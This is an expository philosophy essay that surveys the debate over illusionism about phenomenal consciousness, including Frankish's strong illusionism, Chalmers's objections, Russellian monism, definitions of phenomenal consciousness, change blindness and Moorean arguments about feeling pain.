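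Some materialists can also accept realizationism. For example, a biological materialist could say that consciousness is a biological process that carries out the brain's computations. Chalmers mentions this possibility, and at one point calls realizationism the most promising view for "reductionists and non-reductionists alike". That is hard to reconcile with his claim that reductionists should be strong illusionists, because a biological materialist of this kind believes that consciousness exists. So his list of options is not enough to show that materialists should be strong illusionists, and he has to rely on his case against type-B materialism.

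### Consciousness as the intrinsic nature of matter

Philip Goff defends a position that fits Chalmers's description of realizationism. Goff's *Is Realism about Consciousness Compatible with a Scientifically Respectable World View?* (2016) replies to Frankish's case for illusionism and starts from an observation Bertrand Russell made in the 1920s. Physicists define mass by what it does, since things with mass attract one another and resist acceleration. Neuroscientists describe a brain state by its causes and effects and by the chemicals involved. Chemists describe those chemicals by what they do and what they are made of, and so on down to basic physics. Goff concludes that physical science describes what matter does but not what it is in itself.

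Goff supposes, as an example, that people feel hungry whenever a certain part of the hypothalamus is active, and he suggests that the feeling of hunger is the intrinsic nature of that activity. Neuroscientists know the activity by what it does, while the hungry person knows it by feeling it. On this view, called Russellian monism, the feeling can make someone go to the fridge without interfering with any physical causes, because it is the intrinsic nature of one of those causes.

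Reductive materialists also say hunger is a brain state, but they think a complete physical account would leave out at most a way of thinking about it. Goff thinks it would leave out what the state is. He can therefore accept that experience exists and that introspection tells us about its nature, and give up only the claim that physical science could describe everything.

Frankish considers consciousness anomalous, and Goff distinguishes two things this could mean. A claim can contradict what scientists have found, like the claim that the Earth is less than 10,000 years old, or it can go beyond their findings without contradicting them, like the claim that there is a God who never intervenes in the world. Goff argues that realism about consciousness is at most anomalous in the second way. That would be a problem only if people had no other reason to believe in consciousness. He thinks introspection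 gives them one, just as their senses give them a reason to believe in tables, and that neither has to be infallible to do so.

He also argues that the success of physical science is no evidence against felt qualities. Galileo made it possible to describe matter mathematically by treating colours, tastes and smells as belonging to the perceiver's soul. The success scientists have had by setting these qualities aside does not show that they do not exist. This is a good answer to anyone who infers from the success of science that it must eventually account for consciousness too, but it gives no positive reason to think that feelings are the intrinsic nature of brain states.

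Frankish concedes that Russellian monism is consistent with science, but objects that it adds "a fifth wheel". Because it concerns only what physical things are in themselves, it makes no predictions about how they behave. Its evidence comes from introspection, which nobody else can check. He suggests that philosophers might fall back on it if every ordinary scientific explanation failed, but that it is too early to do so.

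Frankish also objects that the view puts phenomenal properties everywhere. Goff replies that it need not, because a Russellian monist can say that only some physical states have feelings as their intrinsic nature. This version is more economical, but its defenders would have to explain why activity in the hypothalamus has a feeling as its nature when the particles involved do not, which is much like the original hard problem. Goff himself prefers a panpsychist version, which avoids this question, but he has to explain how simpler forms of consciousness could combine, or a larger one divide, to produce a human mind.

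### Illusionism without materialism

Tartaglia agrees with Chalmers that materialists should be illusionists, and that there is "no stable middle ground" between materialist illusionism and the rejection of materialism. Chalmers rejects both illusionism and materialism, while Tartaglia rejects only materialism. Frankish accepts that illusionism is compatible with rejecting materialism, since people could be wrong about having phenomenal properties whether or not reality is fundamentally physical.

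Tartaglia first objects that materialist illusionism leaves people with no evidence for their judgements about their experiences. Suppose someone closes their eyes and seems to see a vivid red patch. Materialist illusionists say that the person's experience contains no such patch, and that the person is only disposed to judge that it does. But then nothing the person is aware of supports the judgement, which Tartaglia compares to an involuntary outburst caused by the wiring of the brain.

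He adds that scientists built their picture of the physical world from conscious experience. If Egyptologists learned that a book they had relied on for a thousand years was completely unreliable, they would have to doubt much of what they believed about ancient Egypt. Materialists who say that experience is an illusion should likewise have doubts about physics, and therefore about materialism.

Frankish answers that only the phenomenal aspect of experience is illusory. If being red is reflecting light in a certain way, someone can be right that they are seeing a red postbox but wrong that their experience has a reddish feel. Evolution has shaped people's senses to track things around them, and scientists can correct the senses where they mislead. This is a convincing defence of physics, because scientists need reliable information about postboxes, not about the feel of seeing them. It is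 a weaker answer to the complaint about the red patch, because Frankish can say what causes the judgement but has to accept that the person's apparent evidence for it is part of the illusion.

In place of materialism, Tartaglia proposes the Transcendent Hypothesis, which he explains with dreams. Suppose someone dreams about the problem of consciousness and wonders how their experiences relate to the brain in their head. If they mean the head they have in the dream, they are looking in the wrong place, because that head is not real. Their real head is on a pillow, outside the space of the dream. Tartaglia suggests that waking experience likewise belongs to a reality outside the space and time that scientists describe, and that people misrepresent it when they think of it as located in the physical world.

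On this view, scientists can in principle describe the objective world completely, but they will never find phenomenal consciousness there. They can still record which experiences go with which brain states, and philosophers don't need to look for extra forces or properties in the brain. Tartaglia thinks we can say nothing substantive about the further reality except that it exists and lies beyond the objective world, so he does not claim that it is mental.

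Frankish does not see how this hypothesis could help explain consciousness. It explains why nobody can find a red patch in the brain, but strong illusionists can explain that too, by saying that there is no patch. The hypothesis also makes some ordinary facts more puzzling. If a toothache belongs to a reality outside space and time, it is hard to see why an injection in the gum should stop it.

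## Whether weak illusionism differs from strong illusionism

Weak illusionists say that a toothache has a felt quality, while strong illusionists say that it has only a quasi-phenomenal property, which introspection mistakes for a felt quality. Frankish argues that materialists cannot maintain this distinction, so those who try to be weak illusionists end up as strong illusionists.

### Classic, diet and zero qualia

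Frankish (2012), in *Quining diet qualia*, looks for a neutral description of what theories of consciousness have to explain. He distinguishes three notions of qualia, with names borrowed from soft drinks:

- Classic qualia are qualities of experience that people can introspect and that are intrinsic, ineffable and subjective, or private to the person who has them.
- Diet qualia are the feel of an experience, or what it is like to have it, with no assumption that the feel is intrinsic, ineffable or private.
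- Zero qualia are whatever properties of an experience dispose people to judge that it has classic qualia.

Many materialists reject classic qualia but believe in something like diet qualia. Manzotti and Perconti (2026) take a similar position in *Quining qualia again. Ten reasons*. They give ten reasons for abandoning the classical concept, including the limits of introspection and the lack of a clear target for neuroscientists, but they accept that experiences differ qualitatively.

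Frankish thinks the diet notion doesn't mean anything. Suppose a materialist says that the way a toothache hurts is not private, because a neuroscientist could observe it; not ineffable, because someone could describe it fully; and not intrinsic, because it consists in relations to other states. Frankish thinks this leaves nothing that anyone would call a feel.

The materialist might answer that the feel is a property that *seems* private, ineffable and intrinsic. If "seems" means that the property disposes people to judge that it has these features, the materialist is describing zero qualia. If it means that the property seems this way in some felt sense, the materialist has to explain that sense, and Frankish can find no way to do so without bringing back classic qualia. He concludes that the choice is between classic and zero qualia, and that materialists, who can't explain classic qualia,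 should accept strong illusionism, the view that only zero qualia need explaining.

In his 2016 paper, Frankish challenges weak illusionism by comparing phenomenal properties to psychokinetic powers. If people can only create the illusion of moving objects by thought, it is misleading to say that psychokinetic powers are real. It would be just as misleading to call phenomenal properties real if experiences had only quasi-phenomenal ones. A weak illusionist therefore needs a concept of the phenomenal that is stronger than the quasi-phenomenal but still weak enough for ordinary science to explain. Frankish doubts that such a concept exists, and he says he defends strong illusionism partly to make other materialists look for one.

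The argument shows that materialists find it hard to describe a feel without using either the classic features or people's judgements, but it doesn't show that they have nothing in mind. Similarly, someone who learns that whales are not fish may be unable to say what a whale is but can still point to one.

### Why a higher-order theory might explain only the judgement

Frankish also thinks that when materialists do try to explain the feel, they explain only why people judge that it exists. One of his examples is higher-order perception theory, on which a state is conscious because the brain perceives that state as well as the world.

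Suppose someone looks at a ripe tomato. Activity in their visual system represents something red and round. A monitoring system in the brain responds to this activity without registering the individual neurons, so it represents the activity as having a single, uniform quality. The person notices something that seems to go beyond what the experience represents about the tomato, and judges that the experience has an intrinsic reddish feel.

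Frankish accepts that a brain like this might produce the judgement. But the neural activity is complex and lacks the uniform quality the monitor attributes to it. So the theory explains why the person believes in the quality, which is exactly what a strong illusionist wants to explain. Frankish says the theorist has confused having a phenomenal property with being represented as having one.

A higher-order theorist can reply that being represented in this way is what it takes for an experience to feel like something, and that nothing in the neurons has to match the representation. This position is consistent, but the theorist and Frankish then agree about everything that happens in the person's brain and about what the monitor gets wrong. They seem to disagree only about whether to call the result a feel, so the collapse argument works well here.

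Frankish's argument works less well against materialists who do not explain the feel of experience by how the brain represents it. Suppose pain is a kind of activity in sensory areas that can occur whether or not anyone introspects it. Then an animal that could not introspect might be in pain, and a person might misjudge their own pain, so the theory does not reduce to an account of people's judgements about pain. Frankish can still ask why the activity hurts, but this question raises the explanatory gap again. He grants that materialists who accept the gap can resist his conclusion.

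Two of the replies to Frankish's 2016 paper help show what such a materialist has to accept. The psychologist Susan Blackmore defends what she calls delusionism. She denies that there is a continuous stream of consciousness but accepts that there are moments of conscious experience. She also thinks that neither neuroscientists nor people introspecting carefully could determine whether people have experiences when they are not introspecting. Frankish answers that if some physical property makes those moments conscious, scientists could in principle check whether it is present at other times. If Blackmore denies this, he says, she should deny that there is any such property.

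Amber Ross, a philosopher who supports illusionism, proposes a more general test. Any view on which people's beliefs about the character of their experience help determine that character is a form of illusionism. By this test, a weak illusionist has to hold that some facts about how an experience feels do not depend on what the person believes about it.

### Schwitzgebel's definition by example

Schwitzgebel (2016), in *Phenomenal Consciousness, Defined and Defended as Innocently as I Can Manage*, reads Frankish as offering realists two bad choices. If they use an inflated concept of phenomenal consciousness, which includes something dubious such as infallibility or dualism, then phenomenal consciousness probably doesn't exist. If they use a deflated concept, such as a disposition to make certain judgements, then they are no longer talking about what they set out to explain. Schwitzgebel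 tries to find a concept between the two.

Schwitzgebel does not think anyone can define phenomenal consciousness by breaking it into parts, as one might define a rectangle. A functional definition would be too controversial, because philosophers disagree about what consciousness does. Synonyms such as "qualia" raise Frankish's dilemma again. He therefore relies on examples, as someone might explain "furniture" by mentioning tables, chairs and lamps, and adding that doors, sinks and toys do not count.

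His positive examples include the colours people see when they press on their closed eyes, a tune they imagine, sudden fear after a near-accident on the road, a craving for dessert, and dreams. His negative examples include the growth of fingernails, the absorption of fats in the intestines, and the brain's response to a picture shown too briefly for anyone to see. Some of the negative examples are mental. For instance, people are disposed to answer "twenty-four" if asked what six times four is, but they don't experience this disposition before the question comes up.

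On his definition, phenomenal consciousness is whatever feature would strike someone with everyday ideas about the mind as the most obvious one shared by all the positive examples and missing from the negative ones. He asks readers not to be too clever in picking out this feature. Being conscious within thirty miles of the Earth's surface also fits the examples, but no one would naturally think of it. He does not assume that the obvious feature is simple, private, ineffable or non-physical, and he suspects that conscious experiences in general are none of these.

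Schwitzgebel adds what he calls the wonderfulness condition, which requires that the concept let people wonder how consciousness is related to brain processes and behaviour. The wonder can be brief, as when someone wonders whether the curve y = x² − 2x + 2 crosses the x-axis, then notices that the expression equals (x − 1)² + 1 and so is never zero.

He thinks zero qualia fail this condition. If being conscious just meant being disposed to make judgements about one's experience, it would follow immediately that a snail that makes no such judgements is not conscious. But people can sensibly wonder whether snails are conscious. They can also wonder whether they themselves have fleeting experiences that they are not disposed to make judgements about.

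This is a good objection if zero qualia are dispositions to judge. Frankish sometimes describes them that way, but he also describes them as the properties that *produce* the dispositions. He notes, following Pereboom, that a quasi-phenomenal property could be the neural property that normally causes people to represent a feel. A snail might have a similar neural property without judging anything, so someone who understands zero qualia this way can wonder about snails too.

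Frankish replies that Schwitzgebel has identified an important kind of mental state and given both sides the neutral description they need of what a theory of consciousness should explain. But he denies that Schwitzgebel has met his challenge, which was to find a concept that materialists could accept and illusionists would have to reject. Illusionists can accept Schwitzgebel's definition because it leaves open what the obvious feature consists of. The feature could turn out to be having properties that dispose people to believe in a feel.

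Frankish is right that the definition is compatible with his own theory, but his reply also helps his opponents. If the obvious feature turns out to be a physical property that introspection misrepresents, then weak illusionists are right that phenomenal consciousness, in Schwitzgebel's sense, exists and is physical.

However, a definition by example does not guarantee that anything fits it. People in the seventeenth century could have taught a child the word "witch" by pointing to some of their neighbours and not others. The child would have understood that witches have magical powers, which none of the neighbours had. Schwitzgebel acknowledges that he assumes the ordinary category is not empty or broken in this way. Kammerer challenges this kind of assumption in *Defining consciousness and denying its existence*, arguing that an innocent definition can express a concept that is not innocent.

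### Whether the disagreement is about a definition

Niikawa (2021), in *Illusionism and Definitions of Phenomenal Consciousness*, tries to find the disagreement by testing definitions one at a time. He starts with a version of Stoljar's analysis of "what it is like", on which a state is phenomenally conscious if there is some way a person feels in virtue of being in it. A headache meets this condition, but losing a hair does not. Niikawa thinks even illusionists accept that people feel something in this ordinary sense. He then adds conditions and asks whether anyone could reasonably doubt that something meets them.

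| Condition added to the definition | Can anyone reasonably doubt that something meets it? |
|---|---|
| People can pick out the feeling by attending to it | No |
| The feeling *seems* different from any physical or functional property | No |
| People can feel colours, tastes and smells | No |
| The feeling *is* different from any physical or functional property | Yes |
| The feeling is ineffable, intrinsic or private | Yes |
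| If people seem to feel something, they do feel something | It depends on whether the definition also makes the feeling non-physical |

Niikawa finds no definition of phenomenal consciousness on which illusionists and their opponents clearly disagree about whether it exists, and he concludes that they are using the term differently. Illusionists define phenomenal consciousness as something that is not physical or functional, while their opponents leave this out of the definition. He does not think this makes the dispute trivial, because philosophers still have to decide which definition best fits the history of the term and the ordinary concept, and which is most useful for research.

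This diagnosis does not fit Frankish well. He says that experiences lack phenomenal properties "whether physical or non-physical", so he does not seem to define these properties as non-physical. The two sides may also agree about feelings only superficially. Frankish accepts that a headache feels like something, but only in his functional sense of the phrase, and a realist usually means more. They may therefore disagree about the meaning of "feel" rather than "phenomenal".

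### Whether "phenomenal" means enough to be worth denying

Frankish complains that the diet notion of qualia has no content of its own. Mandik (2016), in *Meta-Illusionism and Qualia Quietism*, makes a similar complaint about the whole vocabulary of phenomenal consciousness, including the terms Frankish needs. Philosophers explain "phenomenal" with "qualitative", "qualitative" with "feely", and "feely" with "what it's like". Mandik argues that these are all technical terms in this context, and that an outsider can't learn what any of them means from the others.

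A dualist can try to escape the circle by asking people to look inward and notice properties like *that*. Mandik points out that Frankish cannot do this, because Frankish thinks there are no such properties to notice. He could say that he means whatever dualists are talking about, but dualists may not all be talking about the same thing. So Frankish has to say what phenomenal properties are supposed to be before he can explain how introspection comes to represent them.

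Mandik also doubts that there is an illusion. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, arrowheads make two equal lines look unequal to almost everyone. But when Mandik looks at something green, his experience doesn't seem magical or contrary to the laws of nature, and he doubts it seems so to people who haven't studied philosophy. He recommends qualia quietism, which means neither affirming nor denying that qualia exist.

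Frankish replies that people learn the concept through a kind of language game. They attend to the smell of coffee, ask where the colour of an after-image is, and imagine zombies or people who see colours the other way round. They also hear that science has shown that colours are "in" us. Many people outside philosophy know some of these exercises, and children invent some of them. He suspects the resulting concept is partly incoherent but thinks it has enough content for people to deny that it applies to anything.

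Frankish also thinks a person may need some preparation before an illusion will work on them. Mandik's own example of a cognitive illusion is the Monty Hall problem, in which most people misjudge the odds of finding a prize behind one of three doors. Frankish says they could not make this mistake without some grasp of probability. Finally, he compares quietism to a comedy sketch in which a psychiatrist's only advice to a patient is "Stop it!" It may be good advice, but it does not help people who already find dualism compelling.

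This is a reasonable defence of the word "phenomenal", but it makes the collapse argument harder to sustain. If people can learn a meaningful concept of the phenomenal from examples and thought experiments without a precise definition, weak illusionists can say that they learned theirs the same way. Frankish answers that the diet notion is supposed to be independent of this language game. Weak illusionists could deny that and say that they learned the same concept as everyone else, then later discovered that some of the beliefs that came with it were false.

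### Prinz's reply that illusionism is the unstable view

The philosopher Jesse Prinz identifies phenomenal qualities with physical or functional states. In *Against Illusionism* (2016), he argues that illusionism either amounts to realism or creates a puzzle much like the hard problem.

The first argument is about how words get their meaning. Prinz thinks people learn words for feelings from examples, not descriptions. If the examples are physical states, the words refer to those states even if people have false beliefs about them, and realism is true. Frankish replies that people can learn a word from examples and still come to associate a description with it, and that it is misleading to keep using the word if the description is badly wrong. This reply doesn't show that the word refers to nothing, since a misleading word can still refer.

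Prinz's second argument is that an illusion requires something to seem to be the case. If the seeming is a felt state, illusionists have not eliminated phenomenal consciousness. If it is only a belief, they cannot explain why experience is so rich, because people can see far finer differences than their beliefs capture. Frankish suggests that the seeming might use the detail already present in sensory states. A person could represent an experience as having "the phenomenal property with this kind of content", where a detailed but unfelt visual state supplies the content. He admits this is only a sketch, but he still expects the illusion to be easier to explain than real phenomenal consciousness, because the more magical something seems, the easier it usually is to fake.

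Prinz also suggests how people could come to know a physical feel. Experiences present the world in a way that reflects the mind, for example by dividing colours into distinct categories. So Prinz thinks that when such a state is available to the rest of the mind, people learn something about the experience as well as about the world. If he is right, weak illusionists have something to offer in place of classic qualia. Frankish objects that this example shows only that experience misrepresents the world. He does not see how anyone could learn about the intrinsic nature of a brain state by having access to the misrepresentation of colours it produces.

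### When a mistaken concept still refers to something

People have often been badly wrong about things that really exist. In Pereboom's comparison, tomatoes do not have the simple redness they seem to have, but most people still call them red. Similarly, someone might think a solid table is completely full of matter. Its atoms turned out to be mostly empty space, but the table still holds up plates, and people still call it solid.

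In other cases, people decided that the thing in question did not exist. The women whom European courts convicted of witchcraft were real, and their accusers may have been responding to real traits, such as poverty and unpopularity. But nobody now says that witches exist and are unpopular women. Eighteenth-century chemists thought that burning materials gave off a substance called phlogiston. They could tell when something was burning, but after Antoine Lavoisier showed that burning materials combine with oxygen from the air, chemists gradually stopped believing in phlogiston.

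So a concept may fail to refer even if people use it in response to something real. One reason is that the real thing may lack a property that defines the concept, which Niikawa distinguishes from properties that people merely attribute to the thing. Magical powers were part of what it meant to be a witch, whereas people merely believed that solid tables were full of matter. It also matters whether the real thing can still do what people cared about. A table made mostly of empty space does everything people want from a solid table, but a woman without magical powers can do none of the things people feared from a witch.

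If consciousness is like colour, a toothache's felt quality is whatever brain state people recognize when they attend to the pain. They are wrong to think this quality is simple or private, but they can still notice it, remember it and want it to stop. Frankish allows that people could redefine phenomenal properties in this way, as scientists redefined colours. He advises against it in scientific work because the idea of phenomenality is so closely tied to dualist intuitions that keeping the term could cause confusion. This practical reason suggests he does not think the facts about the brain determine whether to redefine them.

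If consciousness is like witchcraft, a felt quality must be as simple and directly present as it seems, and nothing in the brain is like that. A toothache would still be real, keep people awake and send them to the dentist, but it would lack the felt quality they attribute to it, just as the women accused of witchcraft were real but had no magical powers.

Frankish treats "pain" like "epilepsy", a word people kept after they stopped believing that the condition was divine. He treats "phenomenal property" like "psychokinetic power", a term for something that does not exist. Weak illusionists can accept that philosophers' technical terms are dispensable. But they think the everyday word "pain" refers to the way pain hurts, so they deny that the hurting is unreal, as psychokinesis is.

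### Whether the difference is only verbal

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, suspects that the difference between weak and strong illusionism is largely a matter of terminology. Carlsmith (2021), in *Grokking illusionism*, compares the dispute with similar ones about whether morality is anything over and above the natural world. He distinguishes three positions, which in the case of consciousness are:

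- The anti-reductionist says that consciousness exists and is not physical, so the world contains more than the physical.
- The reductionist says that consciousness exists and is physical.
- The nihilist says that nothing physical could be consciousness and that everything is physical, so consciousness does not exist.

The anti-reductionist disagrees with the reductionist and the nihilist about what the world contains. Those two agree about what it contains but disagree about whether a purely physical world counts as having consciousness in it. Carlsmith thinks the difference between weak and strong illusionism may be no more than this second disagreement, unless weak illusionists can say what features felt qualities do have. A commenter on his post complains that philosophers build dubious assumptions into an everyday concept, find that the assumptions are false, and then call the concept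 an illusion.

Others accuse illusionists of switching between two meanings of "consciousness". *The Mysterious Reappearance of Consciousness*, an essay published by the Institute of Art and Ideas (IAI), says that they use the word for felt experience when they claim to have avoided the hard problem, and for something else when critics say that they have presupposed felt experience. In the IAI's *The demystification of consciousness*, Frankish replies that he rejects only a certain conception of consciousness, but he admits that this conception is so deeply rooted that, for many people, denying it amounts to denying consciousness itself.

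One way to test whether a dispute is verbal is to stop using the disputed words and see whether any disagreement remains. If Frankish and a higher-order theorist avoid "phenomenal", "feel" and "what it is like", they can give the same complete description of a person looking at a tomato, so their dispute looks verbal.

This is not true of every materialist who believes in phenomenal consciousness. Even if Balog and Frankish never used the word "phenomenal", they would still disagree about whether a pain is part of a person's thought about it or only something the thought represents, perhaps falsely. They would also disagree about whether introspection misrepresents the brain or just leaves things out. So Carlsmith's argument works against only some forms of reductive materialism.

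There is also a precedent for caution about calling such disputes merely verbal. Joseph Gottlieb once argued this about the dispute between higher-order theories, which require awareness of the conscious state, and first-order theories, which do not. In *Reply to Commentators* (2020), he says he began to lose confidence in this claim shortly after publishing it.

Chalmers agrees with Carlsmith only in part, because he thinks the ordinary concept of how a toothache feels is a concept of the simple quality the toothache seems to have. On this view, if nothing has that quality, weak illusionists are using the word "conscious" with a different meaning.

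The question is therefore about how ordinary thought works, and choosing a definition cannot settle it. Chalmers's answer fits the fact that many people find it hard to believe that a pain could be a brain process. But if Balog is right that people think about a pain by using the pain itself, their concept does not describe the pain as simple, and they can keep using the concept after they learn that the pain is complex. Mandik's doubt also applies, since someone who says that their tooth hurts may have no opinion about whether the hurting is simple. Philosophers on both sides have mostly relied on their own sense of what the word implies.

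## Whether anyone can reasonably deny that people feel pain

Many philosophers dismiss strong illusionism without examining the arguments for it. Some think that anyone who seems to feel pain does feel pain, so the view contradicts itself. Others grant that it is consistent but think it is obviously false, like the claim that nobody has ever owned a dog.

### Whether seeming to feel pain is already feeling it

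A straight stick can look bent in water. John Searle argued that nothing similar can happen with consciousness, because there "the existence of the appearance is the reality". Kripke's point that anything that felt exactly like pain would be pain rests on the same idea. If they are right, strong illusionists cannot say that a toothache only seems to hurt.

Frankish replies that the objection depends on what "seem" means. If seeming to have a greenish experience means having an inner experience that feels just like a greenish one, then seeming to have one is the same as having one. But illusionists mean that introspection represents the person as having a greenish experience, and a representation need not share the features of what it represents, just as the word "green" can be printed in black ink. A critic may answer that only a representation with a greenish feel of its own could create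 such a vivid illusion. Illusionists deny this and say that what an introspective representation is about depends on its causes and effects. They have not yet shown in detail how this works, so their account is incomplete, but that does not make it contradictory.

In another version of the objection, someone who doubts that there is a green patch on the wall can still say that there *seems* to be one. They cannot sensibly retreat further and say that there seems to seem to be one, so the report of how things seem looks immune to error. Frankish agrees that nobody corrects sincere and attentive reports of this kind. Following Dennett, he suggests that people have the authority over them that storytellers have over their stories. Readers cannot correct a novelist about the colour of the hero's eyes because the novelist invents the colour. The comparison shows that a report can be beyond correction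 without being accurate, but not that reports of pain are fictions.

*Establishing Illusionism* argues that illusionists undermine themselves in a different way. They reject phenomenal properties because these properties do not fit into the physical world. But people can learn what such a property is like only by having it, so illusionists must have had phenomenal properties to know that these properties do not fit. Illusionists can reply that they need only the *idea* of such a property, which introspection could supply by misrepresenting the brain. Balog and Frankish disagree about whether introspection could supply an idea of something that has never existed.

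Even Chalmers, who thinks that illusionism is false, accepts that it is coherent.

### Two readings of the claim that appearance is reality

*The Realist Dilemma* (Beghetto 2023) uses "No-Gap" for the thesis that the appearance and reality of phenomenal properties are indistinguishable. It also distinguishes two senses of "appear". Red *ph-appears* to someone if there is a felt red quality, and it *e-appears* to them if they are disposed to judge that something red is appearing. Illusionists say that red e-appears to ph-appear, meaning that people are disposed to judge that there is a felt red quality when there isn't one.

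The thesis can then mean two things:

- On the phenomenal reading, a felt appearance is the same thing as a felt reality. Illusionists can accept this, because it says only what phenomenal properties would be like if there were any.
- On the epistemic reading, people who are disposed to judge that they have a feeling always have it. This would refute illusionism, but it is exactly what illusionists deny.

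So No-Gap either doesn't threaten illusionism or needs an argument. Beghetto calls the result an impasse, since realists argue that illusionism is impossible because No-Gap is true, and illusionists argue that No-Gap is false because illusionism is possible. He thinks the impasse favours illusionists, because they need only defend the possibility of their view to challenge realists. But it favours them only if illusionism is already the default position, as Dennett holds, because someone who finds illusionism very improbable can admit that it is possible and still reject it.

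Her analysis also explains why the two sides describe introspection differently. Illusionists treat it as a process that detects a brain state. That state exists whether or not the process represents it correctly, so the process can be wrong. But if the appearance of a pain *is* the pain, there aren't two things that could fail to match, which is why many realists say that introspection *presents* pains rather than represents them.

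Weak illusionists can accept part of No-Gap. They can say that people who seem to feel pain always do feel it, but that the pain lacks some features it seems to have, such as simplicity. They must reject the stronger claim that a pain is exactly as it appears.

### What change blindness shows about authority over experience

If people could never be wrong about their experience, they should know whether it has changed. In *To See or Not to See* (1997), Ronald Rensink, Kevin O'Regan and James Clark showed viewers two versions of a photograph that differed in one respect, such as the colour of an object. The versions alternated, each appearing for about a quarter of a second, with a blank screen in between for less than a tenth of a second. Viewers took a long time to find the difference, even when it was large and had been shown repeatedly. They found it much faster when the researchers gave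 them a verbal cue, so the changes were not too faint to see.

Suppose a viewer notices that a car in a picture has been switching between two colours. Dennett poses a dilemma for realists by asking whether the viewer's experience of the car was also switching before they noticed. Besides yes and no, Frankish considers the answer that the viewer does not know.

| Answer | Cost |
|---|---|
| Yes, it was switching | People's experience can change repeatedly without their knowing it |
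| No, it switched only once the viewer noticed | Experience seems to be a product of judgement, as illusionists say |
| The viewer does not know | It is unclear what could settle the question |

A realist can accept the first answer. Someone might experience each colour in turn but fail to compare them across the blank screen, and they would then have missed a change without being wrong about either colour. The second answer is easier for a realist to accept if experience depends on attention, because attending to a car is different from making a judgement about it. A materialist who gives the third answer can hope that neuroscientists will settle the matter, but the neuroscientists would first have to agree on which brain activity is the experience.

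Ross (2016), in *Illusionism and the Epistemological Problems Facing Phenomenal Realism*, raises a more general problem. If phenomenal properties are real, the facts about them do not depend on what anyone believes, so false beliefs about them should be possible. But it is hard to describe a believable case of someone being wrong about how an experience feels while attending to it. Frankish adds that finding such a case would hardly help realists, because most people feel sure they cannot make that kind of mistake.

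Viewers in change blindness experiments are usually not attending to the object that changes, whereas someone preoccupied with a toothache is attending to the pain. Change blindness therefore does not show how someone could wrongly believe that they are in pain. But the lack of a believable case of that error does not show that being in pain depends on believing that one is. Nobody can describe a case in which a person wrongly believes that they exist, yet people do not exist because they believe that they do. The experiments strongly support the view that people know less about their experience than they suppose, but they are only weak evidence that people could be wrong about being in pain at all.

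### Chalmers's argument from the fact that people feel pain

The second objection follows a strategy made famous by the philosopher G. E. Moore. In 1939 Moore offered to prove that a world exists outside the mind by holding up his two hands. He was surer that he had hands than of any premise a sceptic might use to argue otherwise. Lemos, in *Two criticisms of the commonsense tradition*, quotes an earlier essay in which Moore makes the same point about a finger and adds, "I know it, and you all know it".

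Chalmers puts his own argument in a similar form:

1. People sometimes feel pain.
2. Strong illusionism implies that nobody ever feels pain.
3. So strong illusionism is false.

An illusionist might try to reject the second line. Frankish, for example, says that pain is real and consists of functional states. Chalmers rejects this reply because he is talking about pain in the phenomenal sense, the sense in which it hurts. He insists that illusionists accept what their view implies and deny the first line.

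Illusionists reply that the argument begs the question, because if "feel pain" means having an experience with a phenomenal property, its first line is the claim they deny. Frankish makes the same complaint about people who say that illusionism denies the data, since the two sides disagree about whether felt qualities are among the data. Realists can reply that anyone who counts only reports and reactions as data has also begged the question, by assuming from the start that the hurting itself is not evidence of anything.

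An argument against illusionism does not beg the question if someone could have good reason to accept its premises before deciding whether illusionism is true. Almost everyone who has had a toothache thinks they have such a reason to accept that people feel pain. An opponent's rejection of this premise is not enough to show that the argument begs the question, since a sceptic also rejects Moore's premise that he had hands.

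In *Illusionism, Moore, and Chalmers*, Loginov (2024) defends Moore's original proof but argues that Chalmers's version cannot refute illusionism. Loginov also points out that Chalmers rejected Moore's proof in 2022. Chalmers can consistently accept his own argument and reject Moore's only if people have better evidence that they feel pain than that they have hands.

Weak illusionists agree that people feel pain, so they can use Chalmers's argument too. However, Chalmers thinks the ordinary concept of how pain feels is a concept of a simple quality. If he is right, the argument's first premise also conflicts with weak illusionism, and materialists who deny that anything has this quality cannot use the argument.

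### Whether it is obvious enough that people feel pain

Kammerer (2022), in *How can you be so sure?*, argues that Chalmers's first premise lacks the kind of support it needs. Seeming obvious in the ordinary way is not enough, because scientists have overturned obvious beliefs before. For example, it once seemed obvious that two distant events either happen at the same time or do not, but according to special relativity, whether they do depends on how the observer is moving.

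The premise must therefore be certain enough to rule out illusionism even if strong scientific and philosophical arguments supported it. Kammerer calls this super-Moorean certainty. He adds that this certainty can't depend on any disputed philosophical theory, because illusionists could then dispute the theory.

Kammerer then asks whether it is obvious that the premise has this special status. Illusionists might be able to explain why the premise would seem to have that status even if nobody were conscious. A realist can reply that the status is itself obvious, but the same question arises about that claim, and then about the next. Kammerer thinks the realist eventually has to appeal to philosophical theory instead of common sense, because nobody has intuitions about whether a claim that repeats "it is obvious that" ten times is true.

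Schwitzgebel, in *How to Defeat Higher-Order Regress Arguments for Skepticism* (2022), compares this with an argument of David Hume's. Hume noted that people make mistakes in arithmetic, so they should have a slight doubt that 7 + 5 = 12. They should then doubt their estimate of that doubt, and so on, until no confidence remains. Schwitzgebel thinks both arguments fail, and suggests three ways to resist them:

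- People can refuse to continue. A belief may be reasonable if it is obvious and true, even if it is not obvious at every further level.
- The doubts can shrink. If the first lowers someone's confidence from 100% to 95% and each later one takes away half as much as the one before, their confidence falls to 92.5%, then 91.25%, and never drops below 90%.
- Later reflection can restore confidence, since people may decide that they doubted too much.

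Kammerer replied in the comments on Schwitzgebel's post that his argument rests on positive reasons to think that phenomenal consciousness does not exist, not on a general duty to doubt oneself. He says illusionists have similar reasons to think that nobody has a special relation to phenomenal consciousness that could justify such certainty, and that these reasons apply at every level and always support the same conclusion. He adds that shrinking doubts do not help at levels where people have no intuitions.

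Schwitzgebel answers that this certainty may require only very high and well-justified confidence, not a special relation. He also suggests that if something is obvious, it may also be obvious that it is obvious, and so on, whether or not anyone has thought about those further levels. Kammerer objects that this principle is itself philosophical and not especially obvious, but Schwitzgebel's argument only needs the principle to be true.

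Schwitzgebel has the stronger argument here. People can know that they have hands without having a view on whether it is obvious that this is obvious, and Kammerer does not show why pain should be different. The comparison with relativity is a bigger problem for Chalmers, because it shows that enough evidence can defeat a belief that nobody had thought to question. But physicists had a detailed theory that made successful predictions. Illusionists do not yet have a detailed account of the illusion, so someone who is sure that they feel pain can reasonably wait for one before doubting it.

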